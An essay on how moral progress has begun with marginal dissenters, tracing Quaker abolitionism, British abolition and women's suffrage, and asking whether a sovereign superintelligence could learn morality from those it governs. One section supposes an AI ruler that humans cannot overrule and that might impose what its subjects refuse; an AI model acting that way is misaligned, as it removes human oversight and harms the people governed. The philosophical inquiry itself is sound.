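# Moral progress begun by marginal dissenters, and whether a far more capable ruler could learn from the people it governs

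## What is claimed when people say that moral progress begins with marginal dissenters?

Moral progress is improvement in moral belief or practice. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, votes for women and milder treatment of animals. Popular accounts of these changes often begin with a person of little standing whom richer and better-educated people ignored or punished. The history site Bunk recounts that Pennsylvania's Quakers twice disowned Benjamin Lay, a man from a modest family who in 1738 published a book calling slave-keepers apostates. The Quaker leaders who rejected him ran the colony's government and, according to Reading Religion's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, belonged to an upper class widely involved in slavery.

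The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws a general conclusion from the history of abolition in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). She argues that powerful people make moral rules that favour themselves and then assume that everyone finds those rules acceptable, so the criticism and disruption that correct them have "to come from below". If she is right, the point may apply beyond human elites. Some people expect AI systems that reason far better than any human, and some would let such systems govern. Whether such a ruler could still learn about right and wrong from the people it governs depends a good deal on why the historical elites went wrong.

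### Progress and error

Moral progress is a change for the better in moral belief or practice, judged by a standard the speaker is prepared to defend. Someone who calls abolition progress therefore has to explain why slavery is worse than its absence, and cannot simply point out that opinion has changed.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell similarly treat moral progress as improvement on the status quo, and drop the older picture of history moving towards a fixed endpoint. They also allow judgments of progress to be local, without assessing the moral condition of the whole world. The end of slavery in one empire can be progress even if cruelty grew elsewhere at the same time.

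Buchanan and Powell also care about how a change comes about. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to the free adult men of the empire, and some historians suspect that he wanted taxes and soldiers. Even if those historians are right, Buchanan and Powell would count the edict as progress in a weaker sense, because a human decision produced a better state of affairs. They reserve a "robust" sense for changes in which people exercise or improve their moral capacities, for example by forming a better concept or following an argument to a conclusion they dislike. A ruler who grants a right because a revolt frightens him may improve the world but learn nothing about morality from the rebels.

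"Moral error" is harder to define, since philosophers disagree about what there is to be wrong about. Realists about ethics hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a moral error is a false belief that a whole society can share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to explain how a fact can be independent of opinion. If everyone believed that the diamond was not carbon, everyone would be mistaken, but if everyone thought it was worth more than $1,000, it would be.

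Different kinds of anti-realist must mean different things by "error." Non-objectivists think that moral facts exist but, like the price of the diamond, depend on human attitudes or practices. They can still say that a slaveholder is in error if he breaks a standard that he or his community accepts, for instance by proclaiming universal rights and then excluding some people. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments do not aim at truth, so when they accuse someone of error they must be objecting to his attitude, or to a clash between that attitude and others he holds. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, so the abolitionist's "slavery is wrong" is as untrue as the slaveholder's reply. They can fault only the slaveholder's factual beliefs and his reasoning.

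These differences affect how seriously to take the claim that dissenters were "right". *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier, 2022) reports two opposing views. Nicholas Sturgeon, a realist, argued that only realists can make proper sense of the thought that their own moral standards might be mistaken. Jesse Prinz, a relativist, answered that finding progress in hindsight is trivial, because people always prefer their current values to the ones they gave up. On his view, a future set of values can improve on the present one only in non-moral respects such as consistency, stability and fit with the facts. Prinz's point matters even to people who reject his relativism, because the dissenters who look far-sighted today are bound to be the ones who agree with today's opinion.

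Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid the difficulty by judging the process of change rather than its result. If a society changes its norms through a process of learning, she takes that as a reason to believe the change was progress. She names two such processes, the reduction of bias and "experiments in living", in which people try a new social arrangement and judge it by its results for those who live under it. The test is not wholly neutral, since deciding which influences on judgment count as bias takes some moral opinion, but realists and most anti-realists can both examine the process. Buchanan and Powell are less troubled by the difficulty. In their view, "abolition was moral progress" is no more mysterious than "slavery is wrong", and anyone willing to defend the second claim can defend the first.

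### Standing, schooling and ability

An elite consists of the people who hold the offices, wealth, education or publishing power of their society or congregation. A marginal dissenter is someone who objects to an accepted practice and has low standing, little wealth or schooling, or no place in the ruling group. Whether someone is elite or marginal depends on the setting. A rich Quaker merchant belonged to the elite in Philadelphia, but in London the law kept him out of public office. Some dissenters are members of an elite and so are not marginal, such as the Marquis de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment thinker who opposed slavery and wanted equal rights for women.

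Condorcet also helps distinguish being better-resourced, which means having more money, schooling and power, from being more capable, which means reasoning better. Historical elites were clearly better-resourced than the people who objected to them, but it is much less clear that they were more capable. Lay described himself as "illiterate", yet Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* calls his antislavery arguments erudite.

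Anderson thinks Condorcet went badly wrong about slavery despite his ability and other advantages, according to the philosopher Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. Condorcet accepted that universal human rights condemned slavery. But he imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that former masters could teach the people they had enslaved to handle freedom. So he proposed gradual emancipation, under which most people born into slavery in his day would have stayed in it for decades. For women he demanded equal rights without delay. Anderson blames bias for the contrast. A defender could reply that the two proposals were consistent because he expected violence in one case and not the other, but this doesn't explain why he so easily imagined the violence and trusted the masters.

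Episodes like these are therefore most relevant to people with more resources. They are much less informative about cases where one party reasons far better than the other, as a superintelligent ruler would.

### Noticing, spreading, changing the rule

A dissenter may matter at one stage of a reform and hardly at all at the others. First, somebody notices that an accepted practice is wrong. The objection then spreads to people who had not shared it or had not acted on it. Finally, those with the power to change the law or custom do so.

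Britain's abolition of its slave trade shows how credit for moral progress can be divided. Tam writes that until the 1770s only a tiny fraction of the ruling elite and clergy opposed slavery, which seems to place those who noticed the wrong early near the top of society. The effort to spread their view began in earnest in 1787, when Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others formed a society against the trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. The campaign used pamphlets, testimony, poetry, sugar boycotts and mass petitions. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both been slaves, wrote books that undercut claims about African incapacity, though Black abolitionists remained a small minority in the movement. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

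Tam's account of how people noticed that slavery was wrong leaves out enslaved people, who were best placed to see it and did not need a clergyman to tell them. Anderson treats each escape and each broken tool as a declaration that the person did not accept the regime. Whether marginal people noticed first therefore depends on whether resistance counts as a moral objection. It seems fair to count it, although a person can fight his own enslavement without condemning slavery as an institution. Cugoano did condemn the institution, going further than most of the movement, which asked only for an end to the slave trade.

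Noticing a wrong may also be easier than getting people to stop it. In his book on honour, Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people had condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery on moral grounds long before anyone's behaviour changed, and that a shift in what people thought honourable finally changed it. Tam similarly thinks the British public already knew that slavery was evil but stayed apathetic because of shared expectations about what Britons do and take pride in, until abolitionists made the trade a matter of national shame. If she and Appiah are right, the dissenters of those years contributed more by getting people to act than by discovering that these practices were wrong.

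### The argument about a superintelligent ruler

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It need not hold power, since it might only advise a government or run its laboratories under human orders. A sovereign superintelligence governs on its own judgment, and humans cannot overrule it. Dissenters would have fewer ways to change its decisions. Petitioners put pressure on Parliament, and boycotts and blocked streets put pressure on American segregationists. A ruler beyond the reach of such pressure would change course only if it judged an objection sound or already cared what the objectors wanted.

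The hope that the governed could still teach it something rests on an argument of this form:

1. Elites have missed or defended moral errors that people below them saw.
2. The cause was something other than a lack of intelligence.
3. The same cause would affect a ruler far more capable than any human.
4. Therefore such a ruler could learn moral lessons from the people it governs.

Premise 1 is nearly undeniable if it means only that moral progress has begun with marginal dissenters at least once. The claim worth testing is that people low in the social order noticed serious wrongs earlier, or more often, than people high in it. A fair count of cases would refute this claim if it showed that elites noticed first about as often. The claim would also lose its use if marginal objectors were wrong so often that a ruler could learn almost nothing from their objections. A fair count is hard to make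 because people remember the dissenters whom later opinion vindicated and forget the rest, which biases the record (a selection effect). Tam's reading of Britain also threatens the premise, because elites who already knew that slavery was wrong had not failed to notice it.

Anderson proposes that the cause is unaccountable power, which in the words Tam quotes "makes people morally blind". People who can enforce their wishes find it hard to tell what they want from what is right, and they bend facts and principles to fit their wishes. Premise 2 would fail if the elites who erred were the weaker reasoners among them, or if they lacked knowledge that a better reasoner would have worked out from the available evidence. Condorcet's case is doubtful evidence against this second possibility, because his picture of vengeful mobs was a forecast, and a much better forecaster with the same prejudices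 might have rejected it.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least historical support. The premise would fail if the cause is specific to humans. Anderson's mechanism requires a ruler whose desires the unjust rule serves, and an AI might have no use for anyone's unpaid labour. Tam's requires peers whose expectations the ruler feels bound to meet, and a lone sovereign has none. Two points support the premise. Anderson also attributes Condorcet's failure to his isolation from the slaves whose future he was planning, and a ruler set above everyone might be similarly isolated. And the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes research in which people reason mainly to defend judgments they have already made, so more reasoning can entrench a mistake. Psychologists found this in humans, and whether it would hold for a mind built differently is an open question,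 but it is reason enough not to assume that a better reasoner must be less biased.

The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. The subjects must also see an error that the ruler misses, and the ruler must be unable to find it alone. Lay and the men who expelled him had minds of the same order, but a far more capable ruler could share the blindness of past elites while its subjects also failed to see its particular error. Whether the ruler could find the error alone depends partly on what morality is, which philosophers dispute. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, holds that reason can reach moral truth by setting aside custom, sentiment and loyalty to one's group. On that view, an excellent reasoner would not need to learn from its subjects. Thomas Nagel accepts this for the wrong of slavery but not for freedom of religion or expression, whose grounds he thinks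 nobody living under feudalism could have grasped, however well they reasoned. Anderson holds that morality consists of the principles people can will together. What they can accept is then partly a question of fact about them, which she thinks philosophers are badly placed to answer by reflection alone.

On her view, a superintelligence would have to either consult the people it governs or predict their answers so well that it didn't need to ask. Advocates of handoff, which means giving AI systems the power to make most high-stakes decisions, have reason to favour the second possibility. But a ruler that knew exactly what its subjects would refuse might still impose it on them.

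## Who first objected to slavery, and who overruled them?

The people held in slavery were the first to object to it. They ran away, broke tools, plotted and rebelled. Few of them could publish their reasons, so much of the surviving evidence of their resistance comes from the owners who feared it. In 1675 English colonists on Barbados discovered that a group of enslaved men was planning a rebellion. According to the historian Katharine Gerbner's *Slavery in the Quaker World*, in Friends Journal, the colonists executed the rebels, tortured others, rewarded the informers, and then passed an act that forbade Quakers to worship alongside enslaved people.

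Quakers, a Protestant sect formally called the Religious Society of Friends, were blamed for a planned revolt despite their commitment to peace. Gerbner explains this partly by the planters' own defence of slavery. Planters held that Christians could enslave heathens but not other Christians, so anyone who brought slaves to worship weakened the planters' claim to own them. They also feared that people who gathered to pray might be plotting. Within a year the authorities had prosecuted a Quaker named Ralph Fretwell because 80 enslaved people had attended a meeting in his house.

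Yet the Quakers of Barbados did not oppose slavery. Thousands of them lived there by the 1670s, and Gerbner writes that all but four owned slaves. George Fox, the founder of Quakerism, preached on the island in 1671. He asked masters to treat their slaves gently and to free them after long service (thirty years, by one account). Frost, in *George Fox's Ambiguous Anti-slavery Legacy*, finds no sign that Fox ever questioned whether slavery was legitimate. Fox's travelling companion William Edmundson did, calling perpetual slavery unlawful on a second journey that began in 1675. When the governor of Barbados accused him of stirring up revolt, Edmundson answered that Christian teaching would prevent one, but that if slaves did cut their masters' throats, the masters would have brought it on themselves by keeping the slaves ignorant, oppressed and hungry.

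Frost can only guess why Edmundson saw the wrong in slavery more clearly than Fox did. Edmundson had come across a ship with 300 Africans aboard and too little drinking water. Fox arrived in Barbados ill and spent his first week there as the guest of a relative by marriage who owned 100 slaves.

### The Germantown protest of 1688

In April 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, a settlement of Dutch and German immigrants outside Philadelphia, signed a protest against other Quakers buying and keeping slaves. The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* (2025) contains the full text. The signers noted that sea travellers dreaded being captured by Turkish ships and sold into slavery, and asked why it was any better when Christians did the same. They applied the golden rule to people of every colour. They argued that whoever bought a stolen person was as guilty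 as the thief, and that a master who took a wife from her husband and gave her to another man was making others commit adultery. They also appealed to the colony's reputation, since Europeans were hearing that Quakers handled men like cattle and some no longer wanted to emigrate.

Most awkwardly, the signers asked whether Quaker masters, who professed peace, would take up the sword if their slaves joined together and fought, and whether the slaves had "as much right to fight for their freedom" as the masters had to keep them. The signers could not endorse violence, but they took seriously the objection that enslaved people made by rebelling.

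All four were outsiders by birth and language, as the English of their paper shows, but not all were of low standing. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* identifies Francis Daniel Pastorius as the representative of the Frankfort Land Company and the brothers Derick and Abraham op den Graeff as original settlers from Krefeld. Pastorius often gets credit for the protest, but according to ExplorePAHistory it remains unclear who wrote it.

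Monthly Quaker meetings ran local affairs and answered to quarterly meetings, and above them the Yearly Meeting made the rules for everyone. The monthly meeting that received the protest found it too weighty to "meddle with" and sent it to the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia, which also thought it too weighty and sent it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to judge, saying that slavery had "so general a relation to many other parts" (quoted in Mueller, *Early Protests*).

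The four had asked to be shown what gave Christians the liberty to hold slaves. Nobody showed them, and no meeting argued that they were wrong. Gerbner counts this as a rejection and points out that many English Quakers in Pennsylvania were proud of their trade with Barbados and thought slavery necessary for the colony's growth. Anthony Morris, who signed for the quarterly meeting, later helped decide what Quakers could publish. Frost notes that Morris's will shows he owned slaves.

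The protest then disappeared. In 1843 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* reported that Friends had searched for it several times and feared that it no longer existed. It reappeared the next year, long after the argument among Quakers was over. The Germantown signers had seen that slavery was wrong 88 years before the Yearly Meeting banned slaveholding, but their reasons could have reached very few of the people who brought about the ban.

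### Forty years of caution

Other objectors soon followed. In 1693 the followers of George Keith, who had broken with Philadelphia's main body of Quakers, published a tract telling Christians to buy slaves only in order to free them. Frost suspects that conservatives hoped Keith's support would discredit the idea. Three years later Cadwalader Morgan, a minister who had emigrated from Wales, told the Yearly Meeting that he had considered buying a slave but decided that worldly gain was a bad reason to do so. He also worried that a disobedient slave might cause him more trouble than any profit was worth.

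The Yearly Meeting answered the papers of 1696 by advising Friends not to encourage the import of more slaves. Those who already had slaves were to bring them to worship and restrain them from loose living.

Richard Hill, a Maryland ship captain and merchant, wrote a poem in 1698 that likened the groans of Africa to those of the Israelites under Pharaoh. He then moved to Philadelphia, grew rich, and became speaker of the assembly and a provincial judge. In his will of 1729 he left his wife a Black woman and a girl, who were very likely slaves. Hill had seen the wrong as clearly as Morgan did, yet he seems to have lived comfortably with it for thirty years.

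Quaker leaders could also keep objections out of print. The Overseers of the Press, a committee that approved Friends' writings before publication, were wealthy men who held high political office. In 1699 Quaker ministers stopped a paper by William Southeby, a known opponent of slavery. Two years later the Overseers reprinted Fox's Barbados sermon. Frost argues that they chose it because it offended nobody, since opponents of slavery could quote Fox on eventual freedom and slaveholders could note that he never condemned the institution. He admits that he cannot prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The Yearly Meeting's minutes then did not mention slavery for about a decade.

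In one surviving slaveholder's defence from these years, George Gray, a minister who had owned a plantation on Barbados, wrote that masters who freed slaves at a time of their own choosing might bring them into a worse bondage to sin. Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation later relied on a similar trust in masters.

The steadiest pressure came from Chester, the quarterly meeting for the country south of Philadelphia. In 1711 its members complained that Friends were buying slaves and encouraging their import. The Yearly Meeting repeated its old advice, and the next year it again passed the question on, this time to the Yearly Meeting in London, saying that slavery mattered more to Friends in other colonies. In 1715 Chester's members declared unanimously that Friends should not import slaves. The Yearly Meeting agreed that importers should be "dealt with", but it also told members to stop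 judging one another, in public or in private, for keeping slaves. When Chester requested a rule in 1716 against buying newly imported slaves, the Yearly Meeting merely asked Friends to avoid it where possible, describing this as "only caution and not censure".

Chester's Friends raised the issue again in 1729, arguing that if Quakers could not import slaves, they should not buy them from people who did. Two quarterly meetings in New Jersey supported them, but the Chesterfield Monthly Meeting opposed any change. Because Quakers looked for unity before acting, slaveholders had something close to a veto, and Chesterfield's opposition was enough to block a stricter rule. The Yearly Meeting of 1730 instead told Friends to be "very cautious" about such purchases.

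Pennsylvania's Quaker-dominated assembly did act against the trade, putting a duty of £20 on each imported slave, but the Crown annulled it. Moral concern was only part of the motive. The Yearly Meeting, writing to London in 1714, agreed that a growing number of slaves "may be of dangerous consequence". *The Act of Manumission*, Sottile's student paper on Philadelphia's Quakers, quotes a judgment that merchants' doubts about the trade came from uncertain sales and sickness among the captives. Few of the men who wanted to limit the number of slaves wanted to free those they already held.

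### Sandiford and Lay

Ralph Sandiford published an indictment of slavery in 1729 over the objection of the Quaker Overseers. He cited the biblical story of Joseph, whose brothers sold him, and wrote that the men who took Joseph to Egypt were thieves even though they had paid twenty pieces of silver for him. Sandiford later moved to a log cabin nine miles outside Philadelphia, partly to escape his enemies among the Quaker leaders, and died there in 1733, aged 40 and in great mental distress.

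His visitor in those last months was Benjamin Lay, who had little formal schooling and had been a shepherd, an apprentice glover and then, on and off for a dozen years, a sailor. While keeping a shop on Barbados, he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping. Lay became Pennsylvania's most uncompromising abolitionist, and Smithsonian magazine traces his passion against slavery to that death and to the other cruelties he saw on the island.

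Lay tried to make Philadelphia's Quakers feel what they already professed to believe. One winter Sunday he stood at the gate of the meetinghouse with one leg bare in the snow. When people begged him to look after himself, he told them they had no such feeling for the slaves in their fields, who went half clad all winter. When a slave owner rose to speak in a meeting, Lay jumped up and denounced him as a "negro-master". After the Quakers threw him out one rainy day, he lay down in the mud at the door, so that everyone leaving had to step over him. In September 1738 he went to the Yearly Meeting in Burlington with a soldier's uniform under his coat. There he ran a sword through a hollow book that held a bladder of red berry juice, spattering the slave owners.

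A month earlier Benjamin Franklin had printed Lay's book, which Lay had not submitted to the Overseers because he knew they would refuse it. John Kinsey, clerk of the Yearly Meeting and soon to be Pennsylvania's attorney general and chief justice, signed the official condemnation. Smithsonian magazine names him among the colony's four leading Quakers, at least three of whom owned slaves. The Quakers charged Lay mainly with publishing without permission and attacking fellow Quakers by name, according to Kaharas's *Benjamin Lay*, and did not charge him with being wrong about slavery.

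It is hard to tell whether Lay hastened the change. Benjamin Rush, a physician and signer of the Declaration of Independence, thought that only a temper as severe as Lay's could have roused people. But some Quakers had been giving up the trade before the scene at Burlington. Early in 1738 the Haddonfield quarterly meeting asked its local meetings about buying and selling slaves, and they reported that their members were mostly clear of it. That year's Yearly Meeting recorded its satisfaction that Quakers gave "so little occasion of offence" over imports. The reports were Quakers' accounts of themselves, and they left out the slaves whom members already owned.

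### Woolman, Benezet and the rule of 1776

John Woolman was the son of a large landholder in New Jersey. In 1742 his employer asked him to write the bill of sale for a Black woman. He wrote it, then told both his employer and the buyer that keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. He drafted an essay on the subject four years later, and his father, shortly before dying in 1750, urged him to take it to the Overseers of the Press. They approved it for publication in 1754.

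The decision was surprising, because the committee had kept such arguments out of print. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that at least five of the committee's seven members in the 1740s owned slaves. Woolman's manner may have helped him. He was careful never to criticise other Friends publicly or spitefully, and he went through the proper channels, which Lay had refused to do.

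Also in 1754, the Yearly Meeting sent its members an epistle against slavery. Friends attributed it to Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, while a modern editor of Woolman's journal credits Woolman. But Kaharas, in *1754*, notes that the minutes trace the epistle to the concern of Philadelphia's delegates, and Woolman was a delegate from Burlington. The epistle's author wrote that custom and familiarity with evil tend to "bias the judgment", and asked whether worldly interest influenced Friends more than God did. By endorsing the letter, the Yearly Meeting accepted that its members' moral judgment might be biased, and offered an explanation similar to Anderson's.

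Woolman opposed slavery, but he needed to meet native people before he recognised the injustice done to them. In his 1754 essay he counted their disappearance from the colonists' land among God's favours to the colonists. He began talking with the Munsee leader Papunhank in 1761. On a journey towards Papunhank's town in 1763, he wrote in his journal that the English had driven native people off good coastal land by force or bought it for trifles.

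The decisive Yearly Meeting came in 1758. Some prominent Friends had bought slaves that summer against the meeting's advice. Others now proposed to penalise only future buyers, or to wait for God to open a way to free the slaves. According to Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958), Woolman then told the meeting that the cries of the slaves had reached God and that this was "not a time for delay".

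In its minute, the meeting urged owners to free their slaves and provide for them, but it penalized only the trade. Members who persisted in importing, buying or selling slaves could no longer sit in the meetings that managed discipline, act for the Society or contribute to its poor relief. Friends Journal's *Slavery in Pennsylvania* reports that the meeting barred slave owners from leadership, but the wording of the minute does not go that far. Woolman and three other men volunteered to visit owners and persuade them to free their slaves.

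Circumstances had helped the reformers. Pennsylvania was at war, and members of the meeting saw the bloodshed as a divine judgment. They gave thanks that, so far as they had heard, no Friend had died in it. Quaker politicians had given up their seats in the assembly because they would not vote for war. Sottile infers that by then they had influence only in the church, and that they gave up the slave trade rather than lose that influence. That may be true of some men, but it can't explain why so many members went on to free slaves whom the rule of 1758 allowed them to keep.

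It took eighteen more years of visits before the Yearly Meeting moved to expel members who kept slaves. In 1774 it accepted a 34-member committee's proposal that Friends who bought, sold or gave away slaves and would not make amends should be disowned, meaning formally expelled. In 1776 it extended this to members who refused to sign papers freeing the slaves they held, and noted with sorrow that "many" still held them. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* describes surviving papers for 339 people whom families in the Yearly Meeting freed between 1765 and 1790. Lay had died in 1759, shortly after learning of the decision against the trade, and Woolman in 1772.

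The rule applied only to Quakers. In 1780 a Presbyterian-led government passed Pennsylvania's abolition law, which freed nobody immediately. Children born to enslaved mothers after the law passed would serve as indentured labourers until they were 28.

### How many Quakers owned slaves?

The historical figures cover different groups, so they are not directly comparable. The estimate for the colony's first decades comes from a summary of Gary Nash's *Slaves and Slaveowners in Colonial Philadelphia*, which draws on inventories of dead people's estates.

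| Group | Period | Share owning slaves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia families | 1682–1705 | about 1 in 15 | *Slaves and Slaveowners in Colonial Philadelphia* |
| Living Overseers of the Press | about 1700 | 1 of 3 | Frost |
| Four leading Quakers | 1730s | at least 3 | Smithsonian magazine |
| Overseers of the Press | 1740s | at least 5 of 7 | *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* |
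| Upper class of Philadelphia | 1730 to 1750 | 60% falling to 50% | Sottile |
| Craftsmen and middle class | two decades before the Seven Years' War | under 36% rising to over 70% | Sottile |

The Overseers, who decided what Quakers could read, were much more likely to own slaves than the average family in the colony's first decades. The counts are too small to show a trend, and Frost warns that his figure comes from wills, which may not match what a man owned in 1700. But the counts do show that the Overseers who blocked antislavery writing had a personal stake in slavery.

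Smithsonian magazine also reports that most Philadelphia Quakers owned slaves in the 1730s. That is far more than one family in fifteen, although conditions had changed by then. The duty on imported slaves fell in 1729 and ended in 1731, and non-Quaker merchants brought in more slaves. Even so, the claim seems high. The same article puts the enslaved share of the city's population at one in ten. If households averaged about six people, there were about six slaves for every ten households, and since many owners had more than one, most households had none. Quakers included many of the town's rich merchants, so a majority of them could have owned slaves, but the claim needs better evidence.

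Sottile's figures for craftsmen suggest that working people took up slaveholding while the wealthy gave it up. She argues that German immigrants had made labour cheaper and pushed down the price of slaves, and that one extra worker helped a workshop a good deal. Slaves, unlike servants or apprentices, could not go on to become competitors. Some craftsmen also wanted the status of owning a slave. After 1758 a Quaker artisan could not sell a slave without penalty, and if he freed one he might have to support that person, an expense the rich could more easily afford. The visiting committees also spent less effort on artisans than on the rich.

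This account is plausible, but the size of the change is doubtful. Sottile also reports that middle-class owners made up just over a third of all masters at the end of the 1760s. If 70 percent of so large a class had owned slaves, they should have far outnumbered the wealthy owners. The 70 percent figure probably describes craftsmen who left wills or inventories, who would have been more prosperous than most. In a 1767 count in *Slavery in Pennsylvania*, the richest tenth of the population owned 44 percent of the slaves and the poorest half only 5 percent, so ownership was still concentrated among the rich.

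Wealthy Quakers appear to have freed their slaves sooner than Quaker craftsmen did. Lay had aimed his attacks at rich elders, and the visiting committees also concentrated on them, so the difference may only mean that people respond when someone tries to persuade them. Still, it counts against a simple picture of virtuous poor and guilty rich. Sandiford, Lay and Woolman spread an objection that the colony's leaders had resisted, but once the leaders accepted it, some of the strongest resistance came from people with less money, who had more to lose from freeing a slave.

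### Cugoano and Equiano

The Quaker debate was among free people, and the enslaved had almost no voice in it. A rare petition from a Black woman survives from the decade of Lay's protests. In 1739 Marotta, a free Moravian Christian on the Danish island of St Thomas, wrote in her own West African language, with a translation into Dutch Creole, to the queen of Denmark. She asked the queen to support Black women whom slave owners were preventing from serving Jesus. Other Black Moravians added that planters beat them and burned their books. Marotta asked for freedom to worship and not for an end to slavery, but she may have limited her request to what she thought a queen would grant.

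Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano could say much more, because they published in London as Britain's campaign against the slave trade was beginning. Cugoano, whom slavers had kidnapped in West Africa as a boy, published *Thoughts and Sentiments*, a book against slavery and the slave trade, in 1787. Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography two years later.

White abolitionists had already argued that slavery broke the golden rule and was a form of theft. The two authors added the testimony of men who had themselves been property. Cugoano also answered a question that the Germantown signers had left open. He argued that a man who buys another without his consent robs him every day, so the enslaved man has a duty to escape if he can. This made running away a moral act by principles the masters themselves professed.

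Some historians doubt part of Equiano's testimony because a baptismal record gives his birthplace as Carolina rather than Africa. If the record is right, his account of capture and the Atlantic crossing must rest on what other Africans told him. His account of life as a slave and as a free Black man would still come from his own experience.

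## Who demanded votes for women, and who defended their exclusion?

Britain's first campaigners for women's suffrage borrowed their method from the antislavery movement. They tried to collect as many petitions as they could from as many places as possible, according to the historian Henry Miller in *The British Women's Suffrage Movement and the Practice of Petitioning, 1890-1914*. The House of Commons received over 13,000 of these petitions between 1866 and 1890, with almost 2.8 million signatures, but women could not vote for its members until 1918.

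Several people had seen the wrong long before this campaign began. Condorcet, a French marquis, argued in 1790 that women should have the rights of citizens. Mary Wollstonecraft, an English writer who had worked as a lady's companion, schoolteacher and governess, published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792. She wrote mostly about education and only hinted that women ought to have representatives in government, a suggestion she expected people to laugh at.

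Working women also took part in radical politics, though mostly in support of votes for men. In 1819 Mary Fildes stood on the platform beside the radical speaker Henry Hunt when cavalry attacked a crowd of reformers at Peterloo, in Manchester. Judy Cox counts 168 women among the 654 people injured. Hunt later entered Parliament and in the early 1830s presented its first petition for women's suffrage. The petitioner, Mary Smith, was a wealthy Yorkshire woman who paid taxes and wanted to help elect the people who set them.

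### Mill's amendment

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a Liberal member for Westminster, brought about the first Commons vote on women's suffrage in 1867. Female activists had supported his election campaign in 1865, as Kathryn Rix (2025) recounts in *The only really important public service I performed*, and in 1866 he presented their petition with 1,521 signatures. The signers asked for the vote only for women who met the property qualification, according to the suffrage history site Woman and her Sphere, and Mill kept to the same limit. On 20 May 1867 he proposed changing "man" to "person" in a reform bill meant mainly to let more working-class men vote.

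Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, contains Mill's speech and the replies. Mill argued that nobody could justly refuse a person the vote without showing either that she was unfit or that the public would be in danger. Women already managed estates, ran businesses, headed families and paid taxes. Some were schoolteachers who knew much more than many male voters. Mill answered the claim that fathers and husbands looked after women's interests by pointing out that people said the same of employers and their workers. He asked for a count of the women whom their "male protectors" beat or kicked to death each year, along with the sentences those men received.

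At common law a wife's property and earnings belonged to her husband, so rich fathers, including members of Parliament, drew up marriage settlements to protect their daughters. Mill also asked members why they did not protect the daughters of the poor by law. If he was right, these men had already recognised the injustice but had corrected it only for people they cared about.

Edward Karslake, the member for Colchester, answered that not one lady in Essex had asked him to support the proposal, and that voting would make women lose their gentleness. Samuel Laing thought that nine people in ten felt an instinct against the change, and said that he would back their instinct against Mill's logic even if they could not give a single argument for it. He also asked whether anyone could imagine Ophelia or Desdemona voting.

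Mill replied to Karslake that many women had petitioned, and that others kept quiet because they had learned not to ask for what they did not expect to get. But he admitted that women lacked one argument that carried weight with politicians, because "they do not hold great meetings in the Parks".

The Commons rejected the amendment by 196 votes to 73, not counting the tellers. William Gladstone, the Liberal leader, voted with the majority. The speeches swayed at least one member. George Denman, a lawyer, voted with Mill after telling the House that he had arrived undecided and would do so unless he heard a better argument against him. John Bright, a Quaker and a leading radical, also voted with Mill, though he had been firmly opposed ten days earlier. By 1876 he had changed his mind again and voted against women's suffrage.

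Some opponents had a reason that evidence could test. The Spectator's *Mr. Mill's Case for Women* argued that women knew less about politics than men of the same class, so owning a house was fair evidence of political competence in a man but not in a woman. That may well have been true in 1867. Mill answered that girls took less interest in national history than their brothers because everyone told them it would never be their business.

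Henry Fawcett, a Cambridge economist and Mill's ally in the debate, described how Cambridge University had opened its school examinations to girls for a three-year trial. The measure passed by a majority of five, over objections that it would ruin the girls' character. The girls did as well as the boys in Greek, Latin and mathematics, and the university then made the arrangement permanent without opposition. Fawcett was not a neutral witness, but his account fits Anderson's idea of an experiment in living, since people who had feared the result accepted it once they saw it.

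### The women who opposed the vote

By 1889 women could vote for and sit on local school boards and the boards that ran poor relief. Those reforms let opponents of the parliamentary vote take a more moderate position, which the novelist Mary Ward set out in *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage* with the support of 104 women. The signers welcomed women's work in education, nursing and the care of the poor, but objected to women deciding foreign and colonial policy or great constitutional questions. They argued that only men had the experience to judge such matters soundly, because men fought in the army and navy, worked the mines and railways, and ran the country's trade. They also thought that pursuing "mere outward equality" would set the sexes against each other.

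This is a better argument than Laing's, because it explains why someone who trusted women with schools might not trust them with war. But it would also have excluded most male voters, who had never commanded a ship or governed a colony either. Mill had made a similar point in 1867, when he said that politics was not the business of most men, but they were still expected to judge whether the government was handling it well.

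The signers were familiar with public affairs. According to the tour company London Town Walks (2017), they included Mrs Leslie Stephen, the mother of Virginia Woolf, and the social investigator Beatrice Potter, later famous as Beatrice Webb. Potter's grandfathers had both sat in Parliament, and Auspos (2023), in *Breaking Conventions*, quotes her description of the people she grew up with as "a class of persons who habitually give orders". Potter publicly gave up her opposition in 1906. She wrote in her memoir that she had opposed votes for women because she had never suffered the disadvantages that other women complained of.

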